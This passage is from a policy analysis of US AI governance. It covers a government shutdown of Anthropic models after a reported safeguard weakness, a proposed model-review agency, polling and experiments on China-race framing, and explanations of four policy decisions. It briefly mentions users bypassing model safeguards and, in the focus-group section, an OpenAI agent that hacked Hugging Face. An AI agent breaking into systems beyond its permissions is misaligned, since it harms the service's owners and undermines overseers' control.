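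The government's refusal to adopt formal rules probably also made the emergency more likely. Without an agreed test or deadline, officials and Anthropic had to argue about how serious the weakness was while the model was already on sale. Frazier and Rozenshtein had predicted roughly this. But a formal process would not have prevented every dispute. Government testers had examined Fable's safeguards before its release, and outside researchers still reported a weakness within days.

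The government intervened in March because officials thought Anthropic restricted its models too much, and in June because they thought it restricted them too little. These complaints are compatible, because the first was about American soldiers and the second about foreign spies. In both cases the administration insisted that the government should have the final say over who could use a powerful model and for what.

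That may describe its policy more accurately than "deregulation" does, but the evidence comes mostly from one company that had quarreled with the Pentagon. Perhaps nobody planned the overall result. Hegseth, Lutnick, Bessent and Sacks wanted different things, and Trump seems to have let each of them get his way at a different time.

### Rasser's proposal for a review agency

In July, Martijn Rasser, a vice president at the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit that Eric Schmidt founded, proposed a permanent alternative. He wants Congress to create an independent agency that can judge whether a model is dangerous, and to pass a narrow law defining what the government may do if it is. Both are needed because the agency alone would leave officials using export law again, while the law alone would let them act on claims that nobody had checked.

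The new agency would build on CAISI. It would review every frontier model for 30 days before release, and outside experts would check its findings. For an urgent threat, it would have 72 hours to investigate and could then issue a temporary order. It would have to publish or deliver a written decision within the next 30 days, and the order would lapse if it missed the deadline. Courts could review the result.

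Rasser would also match the remedy to the danger:

- For a narrow weakness in a model's safeguards, the developer would repair it and monitor use.
- If the model gave moderate help to attackers, the agency could limit access and require better records of use.
- If users could bypass the safeguards on a highly dangerous capability, the agency could restrict the model until the developer fixed it.
- An acute threat to national security would lead to an emergency order and a classified review.

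In June this would have given officials an option between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown. They would still have had to decide how serious the weakness was, which Sacks and Anthropic disagreed about. The process might not have been faster, because a written decision could take 30 days and the actual shutdown lasted 18. Its main advantages would have been a narrower order and a written explanation that a court could examine.

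One objection is that the AI industry would capture the agency. Rasser replies that the existing system is worse, because a company's private, unchecked claims led to the June shutdown. He would give the agency's leaders fixed, staggered terms, fund the agency from taxes instead of industry fees, and restrict job moves between it and the companies. These protections would help, but a president might ignore them. In 2025 Trump dismissed two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission even though a statute limited the reasons for removing them.

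Another problem is CAISI's limited capacity. Rasser puts its staff at about 30 and its total funding since 2024 at about $30 million, and he cites an estimate that a properly equipped version would cost $84 million a year. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), commenting on a different plan for mandatory testing, warns that if developers may release a model once a deadline passes, the requirement is only as strong as the agency's ability to keep up. Rasser's deadlines would have the same weakness, but removing them would create the indefinite delays that opponents of licensing fear.

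Opponents also say any mandatory review would slow American companies. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, criticized the administration in May for considering a review that looked more intrusive than the Biden rule Trump had revoked. Rasser answers that a scheduled review mostly overlaps with tests developers already run, while a sudden shutdown hurts every customer at once and pushes foreign buyers toward Chinese models. That comparison depends on how often shutdowns happen. The review would apply to every frontier release, but there had been only one shutdown when Rasser wrote.

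Other critics of the June order would avoid a new agency. The Center for Data Innovation's *How Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (2026) calls for a clear procedure with written evidence, time for the company to fix the problem and a right of appeal. It compares this to how researchers privately report software flaws so that a company can fix them before attackers learn of them. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, describes a system in which accredited evaluators would test models. An industry body could investigate weak safeguards and recommend that a model lose its certification, and a federal agency would oversee the system.

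A procedure would be cheaper and quicker to introduce than an agency, and it would address Anthropic's complaint that officials gave the company only verbal evidence. But if the administration adopted the procedure on its own, officials could abandon it in the next emergency. Congress would have to put the procedure into law to prevent that, as it would for Rasser's agency.

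## Does the security framing change what the public and lawmakers choose?

Politicians and companies clearly use competition with China to argue for AI policies, but it is much harder to show that the argument changes anyone's mind. The best test is a randomized experiment, in which researchers give similar groups different messages and compare their answers. Few researchers have run one on AI and national security, so most of the evidence comes from polls and studies of official language.

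### An experiment on the arms race

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe published the best-known experiment in 2019 for GovAI, a research group on AI governance then based at Oxford. The polling company YouGov interviewed 2,387 people and matched them down to a sample of 2,000 that resembled the American population, according to GovAI's *Appendix A*. Every respondent read that leading analysts saw an AI arms race beginning between the United States and China. About a quarter read nothing more. The rest also read one of three messages, which GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes:

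- **Nationalism:** The United States should invest more in AI to stay ahead of China. A leaked memo by a senior National Security Council official compared China's effort to the Manhattan Project.
- **War risks:** The two countries might rush to deploy military AI that they could not control. Elon Musk called competition for AI superiority the most likely cause of a third world war.
- **Common humanity:** This message gave the same warning in the same words but quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking instead of Musk. Hawking feared a disaster for civilization but also thought researchers could "create AI for the good of the world."

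Respondents then said how far they agreed with two statements. The first was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The second was that it should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid the dangers of a race, even if it had to give up some advantages. These are the weighted results from GovAI's *Appendix B*:

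| Message | Agree with investing more in military AI | Disagree with investing more | Agree with cooperating with China |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 14% | 49% |
| Nationalism | 48% | 17% | 46% |
| War risks | 46% | 20% | 50% |
| Common humanity | 50% | 13% | 51% |

Only the war-risks message had a statistically significant effect, and only on the first statement. Zhang and Dafoe write that it reduced agreement with military investment "by 27%," which is easy to misread as 27 percentage points. The share who agreed fell by three percentage points, and the share who disagreed rose by six.

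The 27% is probably the drop in the average score. Zhang and Dafoe scored answers from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). Leaving out people who answered "I don't know," the average was about 0.62 with no message and 0.43 with the war-risks message. That drop of 0.19 is 31% of the original average, and a slightly different calculation could give 27%. But the percentage depends on where the scale starts. If the scale had run from 1 to 5, the same drop would have been from 3.62 to 3.43, or about 5%. GovAI's *Executive summary* describes the effect better, saying that the message "slightly decreases" support.

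Even this small effect could be partly luck. Three messages and two statements make six comparisons. If none of the messages had an effect and the comparisons were independent, at least one would still pass the usual 5% test about 26% of the time (1 − 0.95⁶). Oddly, the warning worked with Musk's quotation but not with Hawking's. Perhaps the mention of a world war made the difference, or Hawking's hopeful ending weakened the message.

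The nationalist message didn't change opinion, but this doesn't show that security framing has no effect. The comparison group had also read about an arms race, so the experiment measured the effect of adding the nationalist message to the security frame rather than the effect of the frame itself. The statements were about military spending and diplomacy, and neither mentioned rules for AI companies.

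### Newer experiments

In May 2024 another group of researchers tested longer messages on about 3,000 Americans. Some read a mock news article of about 400 words on AI's benefits, others read one on its risks, and a comparison group read only a definition of AI. The article on risks raised people's ratings of the importance of federal regulation by 0.21 points on a seven-point scale. The article on benefits made people more favorable to developing AI but had no detectable effect on their views about regulation.

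Warnings may therefore change opinions about AI rules more easily than promises do. But the articles covered jobs, health care, education and policing, so the study did not test an argument about China. The researchers also removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article. The comparison group had no article to read, so it may have included more people who weren't paying attention.

In two large experiments, American policymakers and scientists also judged proposals for international research less favorably when the partners were in China. This is some evidence that geopolitics affects the judgment of people with influence, but a research grant is very different from a rule about testing AI models.

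None of these experiments tested David Sacks's May 2026 argument that reviewing models before release could cause the United States to lose its lead. A direct test would describe the same rule, such as a 30-day review, to all respondents. One group would then read that the rule could help China, a second that it could stop attackers, a third both arguments, and a fourth neither. The third group's responses would matter most, because voters and officials usually hear both arguments.

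Who gives a security warning may matter as much as what it says. In *Liberties and Partisanship under Straining US-China Relations*, bin Oslan (2025) argues that citizens may follow their party when they judge a foreign threat. If so, a warning about China from Trump could persuade Republicans and put off Democrats, and an experiment that quoted an unnamed expert would miss both effects.

### What the polls ask

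Polls on AI and China seem to conflict, largely because their questions differ. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) and RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) report how much people value American leadership. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) describes a Fox News poll that made voters choose between caution and speed. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) covers a survey by the polling firm Change Research that offered a similar choice. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reports on a survey that the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organizations, gave to the news site Semafor.

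| Poll | Sample | Sponsor | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | 3,488 adults, June 2026 | Pew | How important is it for the US to be the world's leader in developing AI? | 43% extremely or very, 34% somewhat, 22% not too or not at all |
| RAND | 2,000 adults, spring 2025 | RAND, from its own income and gifts | How important is US leadership in AI, from 0 to 10? | 72% chose 6 or more; 37% chose 10 |
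| Fox News | Registered voters, December 2025 | Fox News | A careful approach to manage risks, or rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China? | About 80% careful, 20% rapid |
| Change Research | 2,702 registered voters, April 2026 | Change Research | Stricter rules, even if the US might lose its lead to China? | A majority chose stricter rules |
| Human Artistry Campaign | Americans, published March 2026 | Human Artistry Campaign | Support for AI guardrails, and importance of leading China in technology | Guardrails were more popular |

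RAND overstated its finding when it answered "a resounding yes" to whether the public shares the White House's view of AI as a contest that the country must win. Respondents did not have to give anything up for American leadership, so someone who rated leadership 8 out of 10 might rate safety 9.

The Human Artistry Campaign's survey may show that more people support guardrails than care about leading China, but it doesn't show which they would choose if they could have only one. The campaign also has a stake in the issue because it represents actors, musicians and writers whose work AI threatens. The Fox News and Change Research questions are more useful because respondents had to choose.

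### Wanting both leadership and rules

Many Americans must want both American leadership and a careful approach. The shares in the RAND and Fox surveys, 72% and 80%, add up to 152%, so if the same people had answered both surveys, at least 52% would have held both views. Swartz found the same combination in Change Research's data. In March 2025, a majority of voters supported keeping America's lead and slowing China's development, and a majority also preferred stricter rules at home even if they made American companies less competitive.

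People can consistently support both AI rules and US leadership in AI. They may doubt that rules would slow companies down much, or value leadership less than safety. They may also want the United States to lead in AI that they can trust. Zhang and Dafoe found a similar pattern in an earlier survey. Agreement with military investment and agreement with cooperation had a correlation of only −0.05, so people's answers on one barely predicted their answers on the other.

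Warnings about losing the US lead in AI may also have little effect on people who think there is no lead to lose. Pew Research Center found that 36% of Americans thought China was more advanced in developing AI, while only 12% thought the United States was. Another 18% called the two about equal, and 33% were unsure. Most expert estimates put the United States ahead, but the public's belief isn't new. Zhang and Dafoe had earlier asked half of their sample to rate American AI research and the other half to rate China's. American research was rated above average or the best in the world by 46% of the first group, and 53% of the second group said the same of China's.

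Of these polls, one by America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling project, comes closest to testing the China argument. It found that 66% of Americans preferred policies that limit rapid AI development and 19% preferred policies that allow it. The threat of China becoming the world leader softened support for limits, but rapid development remained a minority position.

The result also depends on what the poll offers as the alternative to speed. TIME reported on a 2024 survey by the AI Policy Institute, a nonprofit that favors caution. Half of voters wanted the United States to use its advantage to enforce safety restrictions and testing that would stop any country from building a powerful AI system, while 23% wanted it to build powerful AI as fast as possible to outpace China. The first option let voters be both cautious and tough on rivals, so it probably attracted people who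 would have rejected a plain slowdown.

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that voters preferred required safeguards to both no regulation and a ban. The institute surveyed 1,007 likely voters in June 2026 and paired most policies with the strongest objection to them. This is fairer than simply asking whether people support a policy, but the respondents had volunteered for online panels and the sponsor has a position to promote.

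Gallup's work with Eric Schmidt's Special Competitive Studies Project, a sponsor with different interests, also found that Americans favored both American progress in AI and rules for safety and data security. In the same research, nearly nine in ten adults thought it at least somewhat likely that foreign governments would use AI to attack the United States within 20 years, according to Semafor's *Americans widely expect AI-fueled attacks, poll finds* (2025). Fear of foreign attack evidently doesn't make people want fewer rules.

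Republicans and older people care more about the US leading in AI. In Pew's survey, 54% of Republicans called it extremely or very important, compared with 34% of Democrats. The figure was 56% for people aged 65 or older and 26% for those under 30. Yet in Change Research's poll, more Republicans wanted AI regulation than opposed it, even when warned that China might take the lead.

On chips, survey respondents preferred the more restrictive version of the security argument. YouGov surveyed 1,000 Americans in May 2026 for American Compass (2026), a conservative think tank that wants a complete ban on selling AI chips to China. Of those surveyed, 58% supported a full ban, including half of Democrats and 67% of Republicans. Another 33% would sell China only less advanced chips, and 9% would sell it the best ones.

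The wording may have helped the sponsor. The argument for a ban included a rebuttal, that China would never let an American company control its market, while the first argument for sales did not answer the case for a ban. The question also included the claim that the United States was far ahead in chips, which many people may not have known. Support for restricting China did not mean people saw AI as a race. A quarter of respondents chose the answer that AI is "not a 'race.'" According to the summary, 54% called winning the AI race important, but the figures in the chart add up to only 50%.

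### What official language can show

If the public is hard to move, the security framing might still affect officials, who hear it more often. Researchers have looked for signs of this in government documents and hearings. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells labeled passages in their 25 texts with 30 codes, such as "risk," "adversary" and "regulation," and counted how often each appeared. Their clearest contrast is between the National Security Commission on AI and Biden's 2023 executive order:

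| Code | Security commission | Biden's order |
|---|---|---|
| Militarization | 10.67% of coded passages | 1.60% |
| Regulation | 3.34% | 20.32% |

The commission therefore used "militarization" language almost seven times as heavily as Biden's order did, while the order used "regulation" language six times as heavily as the commission. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells suggest that an institution's job shapes how it talks about AI. They also consider whether the president's party matters, since most of the threat-based documents date from Trump's first term, but they call that evidence inconclusive. They cite the commission's 2019 interim report, but they may have coded the much longer 2021 final report, which would better fit the 696 references to China they count.

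These percentages measure emphasis, which partly depends on a document's subject. The highest share for "militarization", 43.7%, was in a report on AI and national security by the Congressional Research Service, which gives Congress nonpartisan information. Such a report has to discuss military AI even if it makes no recommendations. Similarly, an order that creates rules will naturally contain a lot of language about regulation. The sample also can't show how common security talk is in government, because Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells searched for official documents that discussed AI in connection with national security, technological risks or emerging threats.

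Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. Leach grouped statements into themes and found that senators took up three beliefs that industry witnesses expressed: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that its development is inevitable, and that American companies building it serve the nation's values and interests. Leach calls the last belief "AI nationalism."

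Rijul Gupta, who heads a company that detects fake media, warned senators against copying China's state-driven regulation. William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, spoke of "preserving the U.S. lead." Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, worried that Chinese AI would reinforce the Communist Party's values and wanted AI that strengthened open societies. Leach argues that such talk makes criticism of the industry seem un-American.

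The study is less clear about how dominant the industry was. Leach writes that industry representatives made up ten of sixteen participants, but this doesn't match the 21 witnesses, of whom ten would be just under half. Leach also counts Yoshua Bengio as partly from the industry, although he signed a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Leach gives representative quotations instead of counts, so readers can't tell how often each theme came up.

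Senators' later actions are a better test of influence. The subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, said at one hearing that he didn't think AI development would pause, which Leach treats as a sign that he had accepted the industry's view. But his doubt about a pause didn't keep him from wanting the government to test AI. In 2025 he and Josh Hawley, who had been the subcommittee's senior Republican, introduced one of the strictest federal testing bills.

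Software can compare many more documents but has the same limitation. Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, built a tool that scores AI policies on five goals, including national security. They say it measures how strongly a policy emphasizes each goal, not whether the policy works. It also can't show why lawmakers supported the policy. To tell whether an argument influenced officials, researchers would need to know what the officials wanted before they heard it and whether they changed their position afterward.

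### Four explanations for four decisions

No such record exists for most AI decisions, but it is possible to ask which explanations fit what happened. Four decisions make useful tests: the Senate's removal of the moratorium on state AI laws in July 2025, Trump's approval of H200 chip sales to China that December, his refusal to sign the AI order in May 2026, and the Commerce Department's restrictions on Anthropic's models in June. The table compares the security framing with three rivals:

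| | Security framing | Industry money | Party | Real incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Prediction** | Officials do what they think will keep the US ahead of China or safe from it | Rich companies get what they want | Officials follow their party's leaders and principles | Rules tighten after visible harm or danger |
| **Moratorium removed** | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fits partly |
| **H200 sales allowed** | Fits either choice | Fits Nvidia, not Anthropic | Fails | Fails |
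| **May order shelved** | Fits | Fits | Fits partly | Fails |
| **Anthropic's models restricted** | Fits either choice | Mostly fails | Fails | Fits best |

The security framing most clearly fails to explain the moratorium vote, because many senators agreed with the sponsors about China but wouldn't vote for the moratorium. It is also a weak explanation for the H200 and Anthropic decisions, because officials could have defended the opposite choices as ways to stay ahead of China too.

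The strongest evidence that the security framing affects policy is the order Trump shelved in May 2026, because he gave the American lead in AI as his reason. But the effect was modest. Even if Sacks's argument alone caused the changes in the order Trump signed in June, the industry gained only a short delay and a shorter voluntary review.

Large AI companies and investors had far more money than most of their opponents, but they did not get the relief from state laws that they wanted in 2025. Industry money explains the H200 decision better, since Nvidia wanted the sales and had access to Trump. But Anthropic and other supporters of strict export controls also had money, so an observer could not have predicted the outcome from money alone.

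The June restrictions fit this explanation worst, because they shut down the newest products of one of the country's richest AI developers. Another company helped prompt them by reporting a weakness, but that is influence through information and doesn't show that donations or lobbying money mattered.

Money and framing also overlap. Transformer's account of the race story describes companies and investors paying to spread it, so when an argument about China succeeds, it may be how that money has its effect. Researchers could separate the two more easily by looking for cases in which a poorly funded group won with the China argument, or a rich company got its way without it.

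Party loyalty does not explain the moratorium's defeat. Republican senators and governors helped defeat it in 2025, although Republicans controlled the Senate and Republican leaders in both houses had backed it. Critics of the chip sales also came from both parties. A preference for free markets might explain why a Republican president shelved the order, but not why, three weeks later, his commerce secretary told a company which customers it could serve. Hostility to Anthropic may partly explain that instruction, but it is a narrower motive than party.

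Opinion research helps explain why party has been a poor guide to positions on AI. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of seven countries including the United States, found that political ideology did not shape support for regulating AI, while people who saw AI as a high risk were more likely to want rules. The Philadelphia Inquirer (May 2026) quoted Shawn Patterson Jr. of the Annenberg Public Policy Center as saying that "the demand for regulation is not a partisan issue." Researchers cited by the center found in 2025 that Americans' views of AI science were less polarized than their views of climate science, so politicians may have more room to choose a position on AI than on climate change.

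Real incidents can make distant dangers seem plausible. Engagious, a firm that tests political messages, ran focus groups in July and August 2026 in which people turned a dial as they listened to arguments about AI. Warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei persuaded liberals but not conservatives. In the second round, Engagious replaced the warnings with the story of the OpenAI agent that had hacked Hugging Face. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that the story had a "sizable persuasive effect" and horrified many participants.

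Engagious did not run a randomized experiment. It used different groups in the two rounds and changed other parts of the script, for example by saying that AI is dehumanizing instead of that it makes people dumber. Some conservative men still worried that nothing would make China restrain itself if the United States regulated its own companies. But most of them responded by supporting a binding international agreement, so even people who accepted the China argument did not necessarily want fewer rules.

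Incidents explain the timing of the June restrictions better than the other three explanations do, because researchers had just reported a weakness in Anthropic's safeguards. But incidents don't explain why Commerce also barred users from friendly countries. Incidents also played some part in the moratorium's defeat, since senators cited existing harms to children and musicians, but no single event came just before the vote.

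The H200 sales and the May order are harder to reconcile with the idea that the security framing changes policy choices. The Justice Department announced a major chip-smuggling case in the same month that Trump agreed to the H200 sales. Mythos led officials to draft the May order, but Trump refused to sign it. The Hugging Face incident alarmed focus groups, but Congress did not pass a testing bill.

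### Public opinion and the number of people to persuade

Public opinion doesn't fully explain these decisions. A May 2025 poll by Echelon Insights for a children's advocacy group, described in Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* (2025), found that voters across the political spectrum strongly opposed the moratorium. The Senate's vote matched that opinion, but senators may have had other reasons. The H200 decision went against the majority view in an American Compass survey, although that survey came several months later. Voters rarely choose a candidate based on chip exports, so a president can ignore their views on the subject more safely than on jobs or electricity bills.

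The number of people who had to agree may matter more. The administration made three of the four decisions without a vote in Congress, so an adviser or executive needed to persuade only Trump or a few officials. The moratorium needed a Senate majority, and each senator had different voters, donors and local industries to consider. An argument about China that was enough for one president could fail with many senators who agreed with it but cared more about something else.

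This would explain why the security framing and lobbying both seem to work better in the White House than in Congress. Four well-known decisions are too few to separate the effect of the framing from that of lobbying. Lobbying can also work in Congress, as Nvidia's campaign against the GAIN AI Act showed.
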